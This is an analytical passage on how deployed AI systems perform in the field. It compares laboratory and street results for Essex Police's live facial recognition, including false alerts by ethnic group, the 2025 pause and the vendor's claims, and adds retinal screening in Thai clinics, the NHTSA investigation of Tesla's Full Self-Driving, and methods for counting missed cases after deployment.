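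Conditions affected the system's identification rate. It identified 84.2% of listed people on Oxford Street on 7 July, 91.0% on the same street a week later and 93.3% at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July. This variation was statistically significant (p = 0.001) and slightly larger than the variation between demographic groups.

### False alerts by group

According to Jennings, the Cambridge report found no disparity in incorrect identifications at a threshold of 55. But *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that four of the six people misidentified in the study were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. If everyone faced the same risk, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would be about 4%, and the Cambridge report describes chance alone as an unlikely explanation. Both accounts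 could be true if some of the six errors happened at lower thresholds.

The laboratory's results for false alerts depend heavily on the threshold. With a watchlist of 180,000 and a threshold of 40, the false positive rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women, a gap in the same direction as in the Cognitec test. At 55, there were only seven false alerts, from two Black participants and one Asian participant. The laboratory classed the algorithm as equitable at that setting because the variation was not significant, but noted that there were too few alerts to reveal significant variation.

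The individual risk is much lower with a shorter watchlist. If the measured rate for Black women at 55 is right, a watchlist of 2,000 would falsely flag about one in 11,000 of them.

### What could explain the different success rates?

The laboratory tested the system in conditions that made recognition easier. All five days were bright and sunny, two cameras covered the route, and the participants' watchlist photographs were taken the same day. Researchers asked participants to walk through the area the cameras covered and not to look down at their phones. In real use, Essex's watchlist photographs may be years old, and wanted people may avoid the cameras.

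Some explanations can be tested with video and logs, while others need information that only Corsight has.

| Possible explanation | Test | Is the vendor needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Faces were smaller or more blurred in Chelmsford | Compare the sharpness of faces and the pixels between the eyes in both sets of video | No |
| Light, lenses or camera angles differed | Film the same people with both set-ups on the same day | No |
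| The studies counted missed faces differently | Recount both from the logs and video | No |
| The software had changed | Run both sets of video through both versions | Yes, for the old version and a record of changes |
| The training data favoured some groups | Retrain the algorithm on different data | Yes |

Face size is an obvious possible explanation, since *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that having few pixels between the eyes can significantly reduce the accuracy of even leading systems. Which actors are counted could matter just as much. If the software identified 89% of the actors whose faces were captured clearly, but the cameras captured only 57% of the actors' faces clearly, it would identify 51% of all the actors.

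The most informative test would be to run the Chelmsford video through the version of the software that the laboratory used. A result near 89% would suggest that the software caused the difference between 89% and 51%, while a result near 51% would suggest that the cameras, conditions or photographs did. Police normally delete such video within 31 days, so the test is possible only if someone kept it for the evaluation.

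In late 2025, the county's data ethics committee suggested that Essex Police bring the two teams together to explain their results (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* contains no joint explanation, but it reports advice from Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, that lowering the threshold to 51 might not be worthwhile. By the laboratory's figures, the change would identify another 1.7% of listed people and raise the false alert rate by 0.23 percentage points.

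The second figure is for a watchlist of 180,000. With Essex's shorter lists, it would mean about one more false alert per deployment, while the first figure would mean one more correct alert about every 11 deployments. The advice therefore seems reasonable at the laboratory's rates. But a lower threshold might help more in places like Chelmsford, where the system missed half of the listed people. The Cambridge report recommended lowering the threshold.

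### The pause

Essex Police paused its deployments on 26 August 2025, and an ICO audit made the pause public in March 2026. The force's explanations differ, with Essex Police attributing the pause to the Cambridge findings and Jennings also linking it to three false alerts in nine days.

On 18 August, the system accepted a watchlist image of only 1.9 kilobytes, although the vendor had reconfigured the software to reject such images after a false alert in October 2024. On 23 August, an image that Jennings calls reasonable in quality produced a score of 55.19, just above the threshold. The third image, which showed a missing child in profile, produced a score of 75.46. It was 216 kilobytes, more than twice the recommended size. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, but its watchlist photographs of participants all showed them facing the camera.

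Essex Police says on its website that poor-quality images caused all four false alerts. Jennings' description doesn't support this for the last two, unless "poor quality" includes a sharp photograph taken from the wrong angle. The distinction matters because a filter for small images wouldn't have stopped the third alert in August.

The force then changed several settings. A face in the video must now be 60 pixels in size before the software tries to recognise it, up from 50, and a face in a watchlist photograph must be at least 100 pixels wide. These limits may prevent false alerts but could also cause the system to miss people who stay far from the camera. Corsight told the force that it had reduced the disparity in its algorithm and was working on further improvements. The force's account doesn't describe the company's changes or any test that confirmed the improvement. The Cambridge figures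 predate these changes, so they may no longer describe the system in use.

### Success figures after the restart

Deployments resumed in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The success figures come from the vendor, Corsight AI, whose July 2026 press release, *AI Is Transforming Frontline Policing Across the UK*, claims 22 deployments, more than 353,000 faces, 173 correct alerts, 57 arrests and no false positives.

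Essex Police's own log is broadly consistent with this. A version from June lists 16 deployments, apparently from the same period, with 145 alerts and no incorrect ones. However, it also records one "incorrect intervention", which the company leaves out. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, which wouldn't count as a software error but would matter just as much to the person they stopped.

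The number of faces scanned is also uncertain. Jennings reports 2,586,230 faces for the 76 deployments before the pause, while the force's website lists "more than 108,000". Four false alerts would be about one in 650,000 faces by the first count, or one in 27,000 by the second. The smaller total looks like a mistake, because the force had already reported 383,356 match attempts by early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*.

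If the larger total is right, the laboratory's rates would predict about 50 false alerts, not four. That doesn't prove the system works better in Essex, because the prediction is based on false alerts from just three people, none of them White, and so may be too high for a crowd with a larger share of White people. The total may also count the same person more than once.

Arrests don't show whether deployments reduced crime. Big Brother Watch says the Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime during or after the deployments.

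### The people nobody counted

A false alert usually comes to light when an officer checks it, but a listed person whom the system misses just walks on. The force's record is therefore consistent with the system identifying either 89% or 51% of listed people. It had produced 350 correct alerts before the pause, so at 89% it would have missed about 40 of the roughly 390 listed people who had walked past, and at 51% about 340 of roughly 690.

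After the false alert in October 2024, the force reran the video from Southend at a threshold of 40. The original run had produced four correct alerts and one false one. The replay found four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist, so the live system may have missed half of those present. But officers couldn't confirm who the extra four were. They could also have been people who weren't on the list, since at the laboratory's average rates, that threshold would produce about eight false alerts when checking a crowd of 39,401 against a watchlist of 1,322.

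Field records are even less informative about fairness. Essex Police reports no sign of disparity in what happened after alerts, but it doesn't routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists. Without knowing how many listed people from each group walked past, the force can't calculate the share that the system identified. Wilding and Booth report Bland's concern that the system is more likely to identify a wanted person if they are Black, which equal treatment after an alert doesn't address.

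### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

An earlier trial shows that a system can work poorly in the field even if its diagnoses are accurate. Google had developed a model that detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs about as well as specialists. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues observed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed the nurses who took the photographs.

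The model rejected images below a certain quality, a sensible precaution against wrong diagnoses. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics couldn't darken the room properly, so the photographs came out too dim or blurred. Under the study's rules, a patient whose image was rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in the photograph. This could mean a long journey and a day off work, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed uploads.

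An accuracy figure calculated only from graded images would miss all these problems because it would exclude the rejected photographs, just as a test using only clear images of faces would exclude everyone whose face wasn't captured clearly. The researchers found the problems by watching the whole process, and the study's rules later changed so that specialists could review rejected images before sending patients away.

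A later trial of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, reported in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), was more encouraging. The model detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images, and wrongly flagged about the same share of other patients. The difficulties in 2018 and 2019 were therefore not a permanent limit on such systems. The researchers could count missed cases, which Essex's records did not allow, because they had a separate reference diagnosis to compare with the model's results.

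### Driving into glare and fog

Road crashes are easier to notice than faces that a vision system misses, but their causes are harder to separate. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which steers and brakes using cameras while the driver supervises. The investigation followed four crashes in which cars using the system had entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

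In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency was concerned that the system might not detect when its cameras could no longer see well, or might warn the driver too late. Keser and colleagues' monitor, which has a similar task, had trouble with light fog.

Calculating a crash rate from the four crashes would require the number of miles that cars drove in similar conditions with the system on. Judging whether the system makes crashes more likely would also require a comparison with people driving without it, because fog and glare cause human drivers to crash too. A supervising driver could have prevented some of the four crashes. But investigators can find a defect without knowing the rate, for example by showing that the software failed to recognise a blinded camera in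 a recorded crash.

To show this, investigators need the car's recordings and the software version it was running. NHTSA can legally require a manufacturer to provide both. Its 2024 investigation set out to examine whether Tesla had changed the system in ways that affected its performance in poor visibility.

### Monitoring a system after deployment

An incident can show that a kind of harm is possible even when its frequency is unknown. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, about 100 miles away, after retrospective face recognition confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. A log of such cases would help police find faults in the software and in how officers check its matches. To calculate an error rate, police would also need to record how many searches they made and how each one turned out.

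Police could estimate how many people a live system misses by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras during ordinary deployments. Forty volunteers would be enough to tell a success rate of 89% from one of 51%, since about 36 would set off an alert in the first case and about 20 in the second. Comparing success rates between ethnic groups would take many more volunteers. Volunteers may be easier to recognise than people who are hiding from the police, so the test could overestimate the success rate.

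Clinics can estimate how many cases a model missed by having specialists grade a random sample of the photographs it classified as healthy. They should also sample patients' rejected images and record what happened to those patients.

Running the old and new versions of the software on the same video tests an update under the same conditions. Field results from before and after the update can't show whether it helped, because the weather, the crowd and the watchlist change too. For Essex, the same-video test would also check the vendor's claim to have reduced the disparity, provided that the video includes enough people of known identity from each group. The force has promised quarterly reviews of alerts and their outcomes by age, sex and ethnicity, but alerts alone can't be used to identify the people the system failed to recognise.

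The EU AI Act will require some monitoring of this kind, though not in Britain. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetimes. It doesn't specify how to look for missed cases, so a provider that recorded only alerts and complaints could produce a long, reassuring record that, like Essex's, omits missed cases.
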